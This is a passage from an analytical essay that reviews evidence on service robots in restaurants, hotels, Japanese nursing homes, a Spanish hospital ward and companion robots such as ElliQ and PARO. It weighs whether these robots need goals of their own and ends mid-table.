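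Official figures suggest that ordering screens reduce employment. According to QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%*, the Korea Employment Information Service, a government agency, found that restaurants with kiosks employed about 0.21 fewer sales and serving workers each, a fall of 11.5%. The agency also found that most of the jobs lost were temporary. Daum News' *Computerized ordering crashes human employment* puts the fall at 7.6% for ordering tablets. A kiosk doesn't move and would not count as a robot under ISO's definition. It saves labour because guests enter their own orders, which required no advance in robot autonomy.

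No comparable official estimate exists for tray carriers. The largest dataset is in *Service Robots and Workforce Transformation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on 3,636 restaurants. It reports "asymmetric and unintended consequences" for labour costs, the make-up of the workforce and restaurant performance. Lee and colleagues propose that robots may remove some part-time jobs while helping the part-timers who stay, which would explain why a simple headcount shows so little.

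Falstaff's *Japanese Restaurant Giant Rolls Out Robo-Cat Waiters*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that robots halved the number of steps staff took at peak hours in a Skylark trial. The figure comes from the company's own trial, but it is plausible because walking is the one task the robots are meant to replace. It is hard to reconcile with the Korean reports that robots get stuck at busy times, though roomier restaurants could explain the difference.

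The Japanese steak restaurant is one of the few places with a published measure of productivity. Its staff cut hamburgers for guests at the table, which left them little time to clear up. The company first considered using the robot to bring food, but several people's meals brought at once went cold while the staff were cutting, so the robot carried only dirty dishes. Compared with November 2017, the month before the robot arrived, labour productivity was 0.4%, 3.7% and 5.7% higher in the next three months. These figures come from one restaurant and use a single month as the baseline, so they could easily reflect the season. They also look small for a machine that Nichiwa Denki credits with the work of one or two people.

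### The Henn na Hotel

The Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki Prefecture, Japan, opened in 2015 with a robot staff and removed more than half of its robots less than four years later. It started with about 80 and built up to 243, according to Gizmodo. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the number removed as 120 out of 240. These figures seem to be rounded, since other accounts put the number removed at more than half of 243. Much of the published detail comes from one Wall Street Journal report in January 2019.

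The hotel's robots did different jobs, so they failed for different reasons. In the table, "unreliable" means a robot often failed at what it was built to do, and "beyond its scope" means the hotel relied on it for things it was never able to do.

| Robot | What went wrong | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Front-desk robots, including a velociraptor | Couldn't understand basic questions; staff had to photocopy foreign guests' passports | Job beyond its scope |
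| Luggage carriers | Needed very flat routes and blocked one another, so they served few rooms | Unreliable, in an unsuitable building |
| Churi, a talking doll in each room | Could adjust the lights and temperature but knew nothing about the area; took snoring for a request and woke guests | Job beyond its scope, and unreliable at recognising speech |
| Entertainment robots | Broke down | Unreliable |

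None of these robots did its job well but failed because the job was too narrow to be worth much. The Henn na Hotel's mistake was to make conversation a large part of its robots' work, whereas restaurants had taken it away from theirs. Futurism reports that the managers also trusted the robots enough to leave telephones out of the rooms, so a guest whom the doll couldn't help had no easy way to reach a person. They later put someone at the front desk to answer questions.

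The experiment didn't save labour either. The Real Deal (2019) reports that employees had to work more overtime to deal with the robots, and Hotel Management's *Japan’s Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019) says the robots reduced neither costs nor workload. Hideo Sawada, the president of the hotel's parent company, concluded that in some places robots "aren't needed—or just annoy people".

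Better speech recognition would have helped the doll. Learning from experience would have helped too, since a robot could learn that sounds in the middle of the night are rarely questions. Today's language models could handle many of the questions the doll couldn't in 2019. But the doll already had the right goal, to help the guest, and giving it a goal of its own would not have helped it recognize snoring.

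### Robots that deliver to hotel rooms

A hotel can give a robot a much smaller job. Savioke's Relay has carried small items in hotels and hospitals since 2015. Staff load it, it drives to the room, and the guest takes the item out, so people do all the handling, as in a restaurant. Zackory Erickson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that hotel workers would gladly let a robot deliver a toothbrush, which brings no real tip, but would rather deliver a $100 bottle of champagne themselves.

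The hotel robot Relay has trouble with blocked paths and sometimes loses track of its position, so a company in Singapore provided remote operators to help 60 of these robots. In one unusual case, a drunk wedding guest took a Relay up in an elevator to his room, where he and his friends photographed it. The robot sent out strange error codes, an operator looked through its camera, and the hotel's staff went to fetch it. An engineer probably wouldn't have anticipated this situation, but the ordinary fallback of a remote operator and hotel staff resolved it with little effort.

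### Restaurants that stopped

The American chain Chili's began testing a tray-carrying robot from Bear Robotics in 2020, called it Rita and expanded the test to 61 restaurants before halting it in August 2022. The company found that Rita moved too slowly and got in the servers' way, according to Durbin, and 58% of the guests it surveyed said the robot hadn't improved their experience. While the test was still expanding, Chili's had announced that 82% of guests thought Rita had improved their experience, as Dallas Innovates' *‘The Future of Dining’* reported. The novelty may have worn off, or the company may have surveyed different people, but the gap is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys that a company publishes during a launch.

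Rita's performance was only part of the reason for the pause. Restaurant Dive reports that the profit margin at Brinker, the chain's owner, had fallen from 16.9% to 10.3% in a year, and that a new chief executive, Kevin Hochman, chose to spend the money on faster-cooking kitchen equipment instead. He also stopped a drone delivery pilot. The company told PYMNTS that some of the 61 restaurants would keep their robots, so "paused" is more accurate than "abandoned".

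Of these cases, Rita comes closest to being too narrow. It could carry food to a table, but so slowly that the service was worth less than a better oven. It might have been kept through the budget cuts if it had learned to move faster among people. The ability to choose its own goals would not have helped the servers who had to wait to get past it.

At Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, the robots were unreliable at a job well within their scope. Managers at several branches told the Associated Press that the robots were less reliable and less cost-effective than people. At one Beijing branch both robots had broken down, and the manager said the staff only used them "now and then".

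### Who does the rest of the work

One objection to redesign is that it shifts work to staff and guests instead of removing it. The strongest support comes from robots that clear tables. A server at a Korean buffet told Cho that staff used to collect dishes on a cart and sort them by type. After the robots arrived, guests dropped their dishes into one large basket on the robot. This saved staff the walk, but they now had to lift off the heavy, full basket and replace it with an empty one. The server found this exhausting and compared the robot to a colleague who is bad at the job and needs constant help.

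Street delivery robots also create work for staff. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study in Seoul, found that café and restaurant staff had to answer alerts, enter preparation times in a separate app and load the robots, whereas human couriers had come in and picked up the order. "I have to take it outside and load it myself," one café owner said. Even the driving required human labour, since field operators followed the robots along their routes.

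The balance is better in the dining room. Someone has to load a tray whether a person or a robot carries it, so loading adds little work. Guests have to unload the food themselves, but The Asia Business Daily reports that Koreans have become used to this small effort. Unloading a plate of pasta takes a few seconds and saves a server a trip across the room. The exchange is much worse if the dish is boiling or the guest is frail. A server carrying food also keeps an eye on it. Kato, Tagawa and colleagues warn in *多様化した食品提供における食品防御上の課題に関する検討* that food on a robot crosses the room unwatched and that somebody could tamper with it.

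Robots seem to reduce the physical strain on servers. A third of the businesses in Noh's survey reported fewer muscle and joint problems among staff after the robots arrived, and none reported an increase. For *Co-Working with Machines*, Mejia, Crandell and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 workers at a restaurant chain and in the dining rooms of a retirement community. Most agreed that the robots reduced physical strain. Workers also complained about slowness, glitches and a lack of training, and some felt dread or anger when a robot malfunctioned during a busy shift. Bear Robotics supported the study, which makes the complaints more credible than the praise.

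Redesign shifts some labour, but it also saves some. Whether servers benefit from the saving depends largely on the owner. The head of a Korean robot company told Cho that he had thought of the robot as extra help that would give servers more time for their guests, but his customers mostly wanted to employ fewer servers.

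## Lifting, monitoring and patrolling in eldercare

Restaurants made a simple robot useful by leaving the hardest parts of a waiter's job to people. Care homes have bought robots on the same principle, but the work left to people, such as washing, dressing and feeding residents, makes up most of the job. The best evidence on what care robots achieve comes from Japan, where the government began subsidising purchases in 2015 and economists have compared homes that bought robots with homes that didn't.

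### What Japanese homes bought

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes. Of these homes, 26% had some kind of care robot.

| Type | Homes that had one | What it does | What the care worker still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | Signals that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help | Goes to the room and helps |
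| Lifting aid | 7.7% | Takes some of the weight when a resident moves from bed to wheelchair | Holds, turns and settles the resident |
| Mobility aid | 5.3% | Helps a resident to walk, bathe or use the toilet | Washes and wipes, and watches for falls |
| Communication | 2.8% | Talks to residents or entertains them | All the physical care |

Japan's economy ministry says that a robot must sense, decide and take physical action. But according to the appendix to Eggleston and colleagues' working paper, the monitoring "robots" are typically video devices or bed pads with sensors. A pad that alerts a nurse hardly takes physical action, and it isn't a robot under ISO's definition. Many of the lifting aids are wearable. The Japanese results are therefore mostly about sensors and lifting equipment, which choose no goals and decide very little about how to reach them.

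### The subsidy as a natural experiment

The homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, compared with 40 in the other homes. This is weak evidence that robots increase staffing, because the homes with robots also had more residents and were more likely to have a personnel manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a home has robots but doesn't affect its staffing in any other way.

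Their instrument was the number of robots that each of Japan's 47 prefectures (regional governments) planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by the number of nursing homes there. The subsidy typically covered half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. Some prefectures planned no subsidies, and one planned to subsidise more than one robot per home.

For every extra 0.1 planned robots per home, the chance that a home had a robot rose by about 4.3 percentage points, and the study's estimates imply that the number of care workers rose by about 1.2%. If the subsidy plans affected staffing only through robots, the few homes that bought robots because of the subsidy must account for that whole rise in staffing. Having a robot then increased the number of care workers in a home by about 28% (1.2% divided by 0.043).

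The same method estimated that robots increased the number of nurses by 39% and cut the chance that a manager called staff retention a problem by 26 percentage points. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are temporary or part-time and carry fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were slightly negative and not statistically different from zero.

These effects seem too large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is nearly twelve people, and buying some bed pads and a lifting frame seems unlikely to make a home hire that many. Eggleston and colleagues say that the number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, but their estimate is in logarithms and, converted exactly, means that it almost tripled. About a third of homes called retention a problem. If robots cut that share by 26 points, few homes with robots would report the problem, but 31% did, compared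 with 33% of homes without.

An ordinary regression, which adjusts for the differences the survey measured, gives only 4% more care workers, and even that could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes that struggle to recruit are more likely to turn to robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the gap between 4% and 28% would also appear if the subsidy plans were linked to staffing in some other way.

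The working paper's appendix describes one such link. Before a municipality draws up its subsidy plan, it asks local homes whether they intend to buy robots. The planned number therefore partly reflects how ambitious those homes are, and ambitious homes may also hire more people. However, labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, and the regressions control for other public money for recruiting staff and improving buildings. Results were also similar using the 2016 plans, though homes that were ambitious in 2016 were probably still ambitious a year later.

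The instrument has other weaknesses. Eggleston and colleagues had to estimate the planned number for five prefectures, although leaving these out made the effects larger. The instrument no longer worked when they tried to repeat the analysis for 2018, because subsidies had spread so widely by then. The results therefore depend on differences between prefectures in a single year.

*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, Eggleston's research centre at Stanford, claims that comparing staffing trends allowed the researchers to "confidently isolate" the effect of robots. The survey can't show trends because it draws a new sample of homes every year and nobody can link the samples. The instrument makes the study better than a plain comparison, but not good enough to rely on the 28% estimate.

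The survey also counts people rather than hours, so a home that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers appears to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total work may not have changed. An earlier version, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, also found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages. The 2026 abstract omits this finding, and the appendix suggests that the nurses may have worked fewer night shifts. It is safest to conclude that there is no sign of these devices replacing care workers in large numbers.

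### Fewer restraints and bed sores, but more falls with mobility aids

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and 2022 to study the quality of care. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), they found that homes with robots used fewer restraints, such as straps that keep a resident in bed, and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position. According to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), pressure ulcers declined by 26% and falls at night by 7%.

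In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists add that the improvements were especially associated with monitoring devices. This makes sense for restraints, because staff who know at once that a resident is getting up have less reason to tie that resident down. The drop in pressure ulcers is harder to explain, since a bed pad can't turn anybody over. The pad may show staff which residents haven't moved, or save them enough unnecessary visits to leave time for turning residents.

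Mobility aids, by contrast, were associated with more falls. A resident who walks more has more chances to fall, so the falls could be a side effect of a better life rather than a sign of poor care. The aids could also be encouraging some residents to walk alone when they shouldn't. Either way, an aid with the skill to recognise an unsteady step and steady the resident would help.

The staffing effects in this study are much easier to believe. The average home had 7.7 monitoring devices in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people. But the study has no instrumental variable, so something other than the devices could explain its results. A home with a new and better manager might buy sensors and stop using straps in the same year, and the Covid pandemic disrupted every home between the two surveys. Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in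 nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* reports that Lee also said homes with robots wanted more part-time, less experienced staff and fewer experienced ones. That change could leave residents worse off even if the number of staff rose.

Managers seem to like the devices more than the workers who use them do. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey, only 42% of workers who had used such robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said they reduced visits to residents' rooms. More than 85% of the managers thought lifting aids reduce physical strain. A government trial in 40 homes supports this view, although staff found that non-wearable lifting aids took time to use.

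### A patrol robot in a Spanish ward

Unlike a bed pad, which monitors one bed all night, a patrolling robot can monitor many rooms, but it has to get to them. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* gives the best record of how well this works. PAL Robotics, which makes the robot, took part in the study. The robot worked on a ward near Barcelona that treats frail older people with bone and joint problems. It ran for seven weeks in 2025 or shortly before, with a three-week break for repairs and holidays.

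Staff had first suggested many jobs, including fetching blankets and medicines, checking rooms on request and making video calls. The team chose only patrolling, because the robot had to work without an operator and they had just five months to build the system.

Nurses used a phone app to choose which rooms the robot patrolled and at what hours. In each room the robot drove to one or more fixed points, stopped and turned its head to look around with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Software found the person's hips and shoulders in the picture, calculated how high they were above the floor, and applied a hand-written rule to determine whether the person had fallen. If so, the robot sent an alarm with a picture to the nurses' phones. For high-risk patients, it could also report that somebody was out of bed without a nurse nearby, or that a door was closed.

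The robot made its 641 rounds in 327.8 hours, so an average round covered twelve rooms in about half an hour. The log of alarms is less impressive:

| Event | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation alarms | 225 | The robot couldn't free itself and staff had to clear its path |
| Presses of the emergency button | 45 | Mostly to free the wheels so that staff could push it back to its charger |
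| Full restarts | 36 | Staff restarted the whole system |
| Fall alarms | 14 | All false |
| Out-of-bed alarms | 5 | 2 correct, 3 false |
| Closed-door alarms | 68 | 28 correct, 40 false, though staff logged some the wrong way round |

The robot raised a navigation alarm about once every 87 minutes of patrolling, or once every 34 room visits, so it completed about 97% of its visits without help. If the alarms came at random, a robot this reliable would still need help on about 30% of its twelve-room rounds, because the success rates of the separate visits multiply.

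Three patients fell during the study, and the robot missed all three because it was idle or in other rooms. On average it patrolled for less than seven hours a day. Patrolling longer would have improved its chance of finding someone on the floor, but at the same failure rate, patrolling around the clock would have increased navigation alarms from four or five a day to 16 or 17.

The false fall alarms were a minor problem. There were only 14 in 7,656 room visits, and staff had asked the team to report every possible fall, even if that meant some false alarms. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the robot could recognise a fall. It was never in the room for a real one, and it did not detect a member of staff who lay down on the floor to test it. That person said, "We no longer have confidence in it."

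Other staff kept using the robot. Their ratings of its ease of use dropped in the first two weeks and then recovered. Use fell when patients and staff from a palliative ward moved in, but later returned to its earlier level. Anybody on the shift could fix the failures quickly. Some people liked having the robot there. "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can," said one enthusiast, and several patients said they felt watched over.

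The study calls this a possible placebo effect. It also notes that the hospital's managers supported the project and that researchers visited weekly with questionnaires, so some staff may have used the robot because people expected them to. Feeling safe has some value for a frightened patient, but it would be dangerous if nurses checked rooms less often because of a robot that had never found a fall.

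The study attributes the missed and false detections to poor distance measurements, which a better sensor would improve, and recommends teaching the robot more ways to get past an obstacle. Staff complained about the bright screen at night and wanted the robot to announce itself before entering, so the team dimmed the screen and added a sound. None of the main failures came from a lack of goals, and a drive to explore wouldn't have put the robot in the right room at the right time.

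It is also unclear whether the ward needed a moving robot. The team used this one because they already had it. A sensor over each bed would have been on during all three falls and would never have got stuck behind a trolley. However, a hospital would have to fit them in every room and might worry about permanent cameras.

### Robots that needed care themselves

James Wright's ethnography *Robots Won't Save Japan* is much bleaker than the economists' accounts. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes spending seven months in a Japanese care home. He first observed how staff worked without robots, then followed the introduction of three: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry robot seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid. Wright calls the attempts to use them failures. The home's director decided that none of them had saved enough work, and the home stopped using them.

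According to a passage on the research in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, "the care robots themselves required care." Staff had to move, clean and start the robots, watch them during use and put them away afterwards. They also had to explain the robots repeatedly to residents, many of whom had dementia and soon forgot the explanation. The Spanish ward had a milder version of the same problem.

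Wright and the economists can both be right, because they studied different machines. Nobody has to move an installed bed pad, explain it to a resident or stand next to it, whereas robots like Hug and Pepper need a person every time they do anything. Only 3.3% of the homes in the 2017 survey had a lifting aid that staff didn't wear, and only 2.8% had a communication robot, so the survey's averages aren't much evidence about machines like these.

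The surveys may also miss failures, because a home that tried a robot and sent it back would probably count as a home without robots. The homes that still have one are likely to be those where it worked. Wright, however, followed three robots in one home, which can show how a robot creates work but not how often this happens. Eggleston and colleagues accept that robots create work, noting technical problems, maintenance and the job of helping residents deal with the robots.

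### Washing, dressing and feeding

More than 60% of the residents in the 2017 survey were in the top two of Japan's five levels of care need. At the highest level, a person can't eat or use the toilet alone. Only 2.9% of homes had a robot that helps with bathing, and 0.5% had one that helps with using the toilet. Bed pads, lifting frames and patrol robots do none of these tasks, but Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which feeding robots let some patients eat more independently and automated baths did part of the washing.

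A care worker putting a shirt on a man with a stiff shoulder eases the sleeve over the bad arm first, holding his elbow with one hand and the cloth with the other. She feels how far the joint will go and stops when he winces. If he leans the wrong way, she has to support him without letting go of the shirt. A robot would need hands that feel pressure, control over cloth as it changes shape, and enough strength to support a person without bruising them. A force limit like the one on Schulze and colleagues' robot is sensible for opening doors, but a robot can't wash anybody if it treats firm contact as a fault.

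These are skills, and robots' lack of them is enough to explain why care homes don't have robots that wash and dress people. They are also hard to practise, because a robot learning to wash people can't be allowed to hurt even one resident, whereas a delivery robot can fail at a door twenty times. The washing robot would have to learn most of what it needs from simulations, dummies, healthy volunteers and recordings of skilled carers. A curiosity reward might be useful with a dummy, but with a real resident it would encourage the robot to try a new way of bending an arm because it didn't know what would happen.

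Better robots may arrive quickly, but care homes can't rely on them yet. News Arena India reports that Chinese companies are expanding the market with cheaper care robots and humanoids, but that robots able to feed and wash people are still a long way off. The use of Pepper in Wright's care home suggests that a humanoid body doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Bodily care also needs judgement. Suppose a woman with dementia refuses her bath. Her carer might wait ten minutes, offer a flannel instead, find a colleague she likes better or leave it until tomorrow. The right choice depends on whether she is frightened, in pain or not in the mood, and on how long ago she last washed. While washing her, the carer may also notice a red patch on her heel that could become a pressure ulcer. Designers can write a rule that the robot must stop when a resident says no, but they can't write one for every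 reason she might refuse. Today's language models could probably suggest sensible options if somebody described the situation, but the robot would have to notice the fear or the red heel by itself.

Keeping a resident clean and comfortable is the best case in eldercare for a robot that works out some of its goals, because nobody can list in advance everything the task will require on a given morning. But the purpose still comes from people, as in Baldassarre and colleagues' purpose framework, and the robot only has to find the steps that serve it. It would need a lot of freedom in choosing those steps, and probably some knowledge of each resident, but no drive of its own.

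One could object that good carers do have such a drive, since caring what happens to residents makes them thorough when nobody is checking and patient with residents who hit them. A robot doesn't need that motive to be thorough, because it doesn't get tired or resentful and will check residents' heels every morning if instructed to. Concern for the resident might still help guide it in situations its instructions don't cover. That motivation to look after somebody would be very different from the curiosity that most research on self-motivated robots tries to build.

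Some residents may also not want a machine to do this work at all. Eggleston and colleagues report that nursing staff accept robots for heavy or indirect tasks but worry more about bathing and feeding, because a robot would take human touch out of them. Some residents may prefer a machine's help with using the toilet, since it could spare them embarrassment. For those who value the daily wash partly because another person gives it, even a robot with perfect dexterity and excellent judgement would be a poor substitute, whether or not it set its own goals.

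## Acting unasked: companion robots for older people

Many older people live alone, without the staff that care home residents have around them. Companion robots now talk to some of them, play games with them and remind them of things. These robots are the best everyday case for self-motivation. A hospital cart can wait for its next request, but someone who is lonely or forgetful may never ask for anything, and a companion that only answered would then do nothing. It has to act unasked, which sounds like having goals of its own.

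### Initiative without self-motivation

Initiative means starting an action that nobody requested at that moment, under a rule or purpose that people have set. A self-motivated robot would also come up with the goal itself. Initiative and self-motivation look the same to the user, so telling them apart requires knowing where the goal came from.

AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, a robot that rolls out of a hallway several times a day and asks a New Hampshire couple, "Do you want to exercise now?" A timer is enough for this. A scheduled round needs a timer and a list of rooms. An opening remark also needs a sensor and a rule, such as "The first time the camera sees the user after six in the morning, say good morning and ask how they slept." The nurse who wanted Florence to offer patients a blanket was asking for a rule like this.

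Behaviour that seems spontaneous can be scripted. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, by Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, describes SYMPARTNER, a German home robot that could start dancing unannounced because its designers thought surprises would cheer people up.

Research on "proactive" robots seldom separates initiative from self-motivation. *ComPeer* (2024), a paper on a peer-support chatbot, cites a definition that treats any anticipatory action a robot initiates as proactive, whether it affects the robot or someone else. Like Beer, Fisk and Rogers's definition of autonomy, this definition applies whether the robot is prompted by a timer or by a drive of its own.

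Older people seem to want a robot that acts unprompted only on instructions they have already given it. The European project Hobbit, which built a one-armed home robot, surveyed 113 older people. About 78% wanted reminders of appointments and 62% wanted the robot to be active at night, but 73% also agreed that it should do only what they asked. A reminder that the owner has set up in advance is consistent with both the wish for reminders and the wish for control.

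### How a companion decides when to speak

The standard approach goes back to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz in 1999. As *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) summarises it, a system should balance the value of acting against the cost of interrupting. In its simplest form, the robot speaks if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the person needs or would welcome the remark, *b* is the benefit if so, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

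Suppose a companion robot speaks unasked only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for interrupting. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a woman has forgotten her tablet, and a reminder would then be worth 20 points, so its expected benefit is 4 points. A quiz would be worth 2 points if she enjoyed it, and there is a 30% chance that she would, so its expected benefit is 0.6 points. If she is alone and idle, the penalty is 1 point, so the robot mentions the tablet but doesn't offer the quiz. If her sister is visiting, the penalty is 5 points, so the robot postpones both. The robot also needs a daily limit, or a penalty that rises with each interruption, because twenty remarks that each pass this test could still be very annoying.

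Most of the engineering goes into estimating *p* and *c*. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews research showing that people's openness to an interruption depends on what they are doing, what the message is about, who sent it and how they reacted to earlier messages. SYMPARTNER had a crude version of this. Its designers wrote scripts for waking up, leaving home and going to bed, triggered by either the clock or a program that classified the situation.

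ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, has a much richer model of its user. According to the company's *Proactivity 101* (2019), the user first sets goals with the robot's help, such as keeping in touch with family. If she hasn't spoken to a relative for a while, ElliQ may suggest a video call. It learns how many suggestions a day she likes, at what hours and in what tone, and is meant to stay quiet when she is busy or has friends over. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) adds that the algorithm weighs her mood and her reactions to earlier suggestions. ElliQ now converses using several language models, managed by a program that The Robot Report calls a "relationship orchestrator".

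ElliQ can choose how and when to pursue its goals, and it learns, but those goals come from its user and its maker, who may want different things. The abstract of a 2026 talk at the Embedded Vision Summit describes ElliQ as timing its actions to maximise engagement. By that measure, a woman who has taken up bridge and now hardly talks to her robot would count as a failure. Outsiders can't check how the robot weighs her interests against engagement because its software is proprietary, as *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out. The same paper collects complaints from other studies that proactive robots talk too much, intrude, patronise people and threaten their independence.

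A robot that talks more can also be less helpful. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to get out of an escape room with a humanoid robot. They interacted with the robot far more when it joined in unasked, but their success rate was 71%, compared with 93% when it spoke only if addressed. The difference may be due to chance, and results from an escape room may not apply to lonely people at home. Still, it is a reason not to treat the number of interactions as a measure of benefit. As a compromise, a robot can confirm that someone needs help before giving it. In a study that *ComPeer* cites, users of such a robot felt they had enough chance to express themselves.

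### ElliQ in New York

New York State's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to older people to reduce loneliness. By September 2023, it had given out more than 300 of a planned 834 robots, according to Fortune (2023). The agency reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, and *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) still repeats that figure.

It is unclear what fell by 95%. Broadbent and colleagues repeat the figure without explaining it, but they asked people in their own survey whether they felt less lonely, so 95% may be the share who said yes rather than the size of any fall. The figure comes from 107 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, so it excludes anyone who gave up in the first month. There was no comparison group. In these programmes, ElliQ usually asked the survey questions itself, and people who have grown fond of a robot may not like to tell it that it hasn't helped.

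Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker, give a more careful account of a survey across several North American programmes. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the others felt any benefit, the true share of users who felt less lonely would be about 50%. That would still be a lot of people, but the survey relied on users' judgements of their own feelings and had no comparison group. Broadbent and colleagues also report that some users found the robot's prompting surprising or annoying, and that it suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

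A randomised trial would settle much of this, and Broadbent told The Robot Report that it should be the next step. The registry entry for one such trial, Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, lists it as completed but gives no results. The trial involved 54 people aged 70 or over, some of whom got ElliQ for eight weeks while the rest waited to receive it. Public funding is already available, since Intuition Robotics (2026) refers to statewide reimbursement in Washington State.

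Because that trial compares ElliQ users with people on a waiting list, even a good result would show only that having the robot is better than not having it. The role of initiative would remain unclear, although ElliQ started 3.6 of the 6.3 interactions it had each day with an average test user in April and May 2020. To show that speaking first matters, researchers would have to give half the users an ElliQ that spoke only when spoken to.

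### Trials with comparison groups

The best trial of a talking companion in people's homes is Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. It randomly assigned 73 lonely people in Japan who lived alone to either four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or no service. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). This is a modest effect, since the researchers had assumed when planning the trial that a difference of 7 points would be meaningful. Nearly all the participants were women, everybody knew which group they were in, and a company that provides the service paid for the study.

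BOCCO emo started conversations each morning and evening with preprogrammed greetings and quizzes. When someone replied, a human operator read the message and wrote the answer that the robot spoke. The trial is therefore decent evidence for scheduled conversation starters combined with human company, but it provides very little evidence about robots that act on their own motives.

PARO, a robot seal, has been studied far more than any other companion robot. Sixteen of the 20 studies of people with dementia in *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* used it. PARO moves its head and flippers, coos, and responds to touch and sound. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* notes that it also has a basic model of emotions, which lets it act happy, angry or sleepy. It doesn't make suggestions or give reminders.

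*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises a New Zealand trial that compared 17 people who spent two afternoons a week with PARO, a robot seal, with 17 who had crafts, films or bingo. Quality of life did not differ, but loneliness was lower in the PARO group, by 7 points according to Murayama and Takase. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes another study, in which 30 residents met either PARO or a stuffed lion and talked more to PARO. The comparison is useful because both are soft toys and only PARO responds, but the groups were tiny.

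The latest trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to one or three weekly sessions with PARO, a robotic seal. Everyone had the seal, so the trial doesn't test whether PARO works. More sessions reduced the burden on caregivers, but the improvement in residents' symptoms could have been due to chance.

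Together, the PARO trials weaken the premise that a companion robot has to act unasked, because people with dementia seem to get some comfort from a robotic seal that mostly reacts. However, care staff often start the interaction by bringing them the seal, and someone living alone has nobody to do that.

### Two robots loose in people's homes

SYMPARTNER and Hobbit could go and find their users, which ElliQ can't do. In Gross and colleagues' field study of SYMPARTNER, each of the 20 participants had the robot for only seven days, although the study is often described by its total length of 20 weeks. The participants were 62 to 94 years old and lived alone in two housing complexes in Erfurt. On the first day the team mapped each flat and removed awkward carpets. For the next five days the robot ran with no team member present, although engineers could restart a crashed program remotely.

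In the 11 tests with activity logs, the robot started an average of 91 interactions per person and the person started 113. The robot worked about 90% of the time, but only 39% of the time in one flat. Before starting an interaction, it had to find its user, and it succeeded in 78% of 798 searches. Most failures happened because furniture hid the person or the person was out.

Eleven of the 20 participants reacted well to the robot's reminders and suggestions. Gross and colleagues report 90% approval in the second half of the study, which implies that only one or two people in the first half liked them. They attribute the increase to more frequent reminders, but the robot had also become more reliable by then, which seems at least as likely an explanation. There was no control group, a week is too short for the novelty to wear off, and the team admits that most of the testers were patient,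 fairly tech-savvy and eager for the project to succeed.

When SYMPARTNER got stuck, it said it was confused and asked for help, which most people found endearing. Hobbit's trials suggest that people become less fond of a robot that keeps failing. Eighteen older people in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had Hobbit for three weeks, and it failed often. They valued its ability to pick things up from the floor most, but this worked without difficulty on only 18% of the 372 days. Their attachment to the robot weakened over the three weeks, mainly because of the faults, and they felt no safer from falling at the end than at the beginning. Users could choose what Hobbit did, and the team concluded that people reject a robot that keeps telling them to drink but accept reminders they have set themselves.

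These were failures of execution. A robot that can't find its user behind an armchair has enough initiative but can't act on it.

### A patient on the floor

A courier robot taking blood to an operating theatre at three in the morning finds a patient lying in the corridor. Nobody has asked it to help patients. Deciding whether to act unasked is harder here than with small talk, because ignoring the patient would be appalling but the delivery also matters.

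Engineers could give the robot a fixed rule to stop when it finds a person on the floor, alert the nurses and stay until one arrives. They could give it a broad purpose, such as keeping people safe while making deliveries, and let it work out the steps. Or they could build in a drive to look after people and let it form its own goals. The table shows what each robot would probably do.

| Situation | Fixed rule | Broad purpose | Drive to look after people |
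|---|---|---|---|
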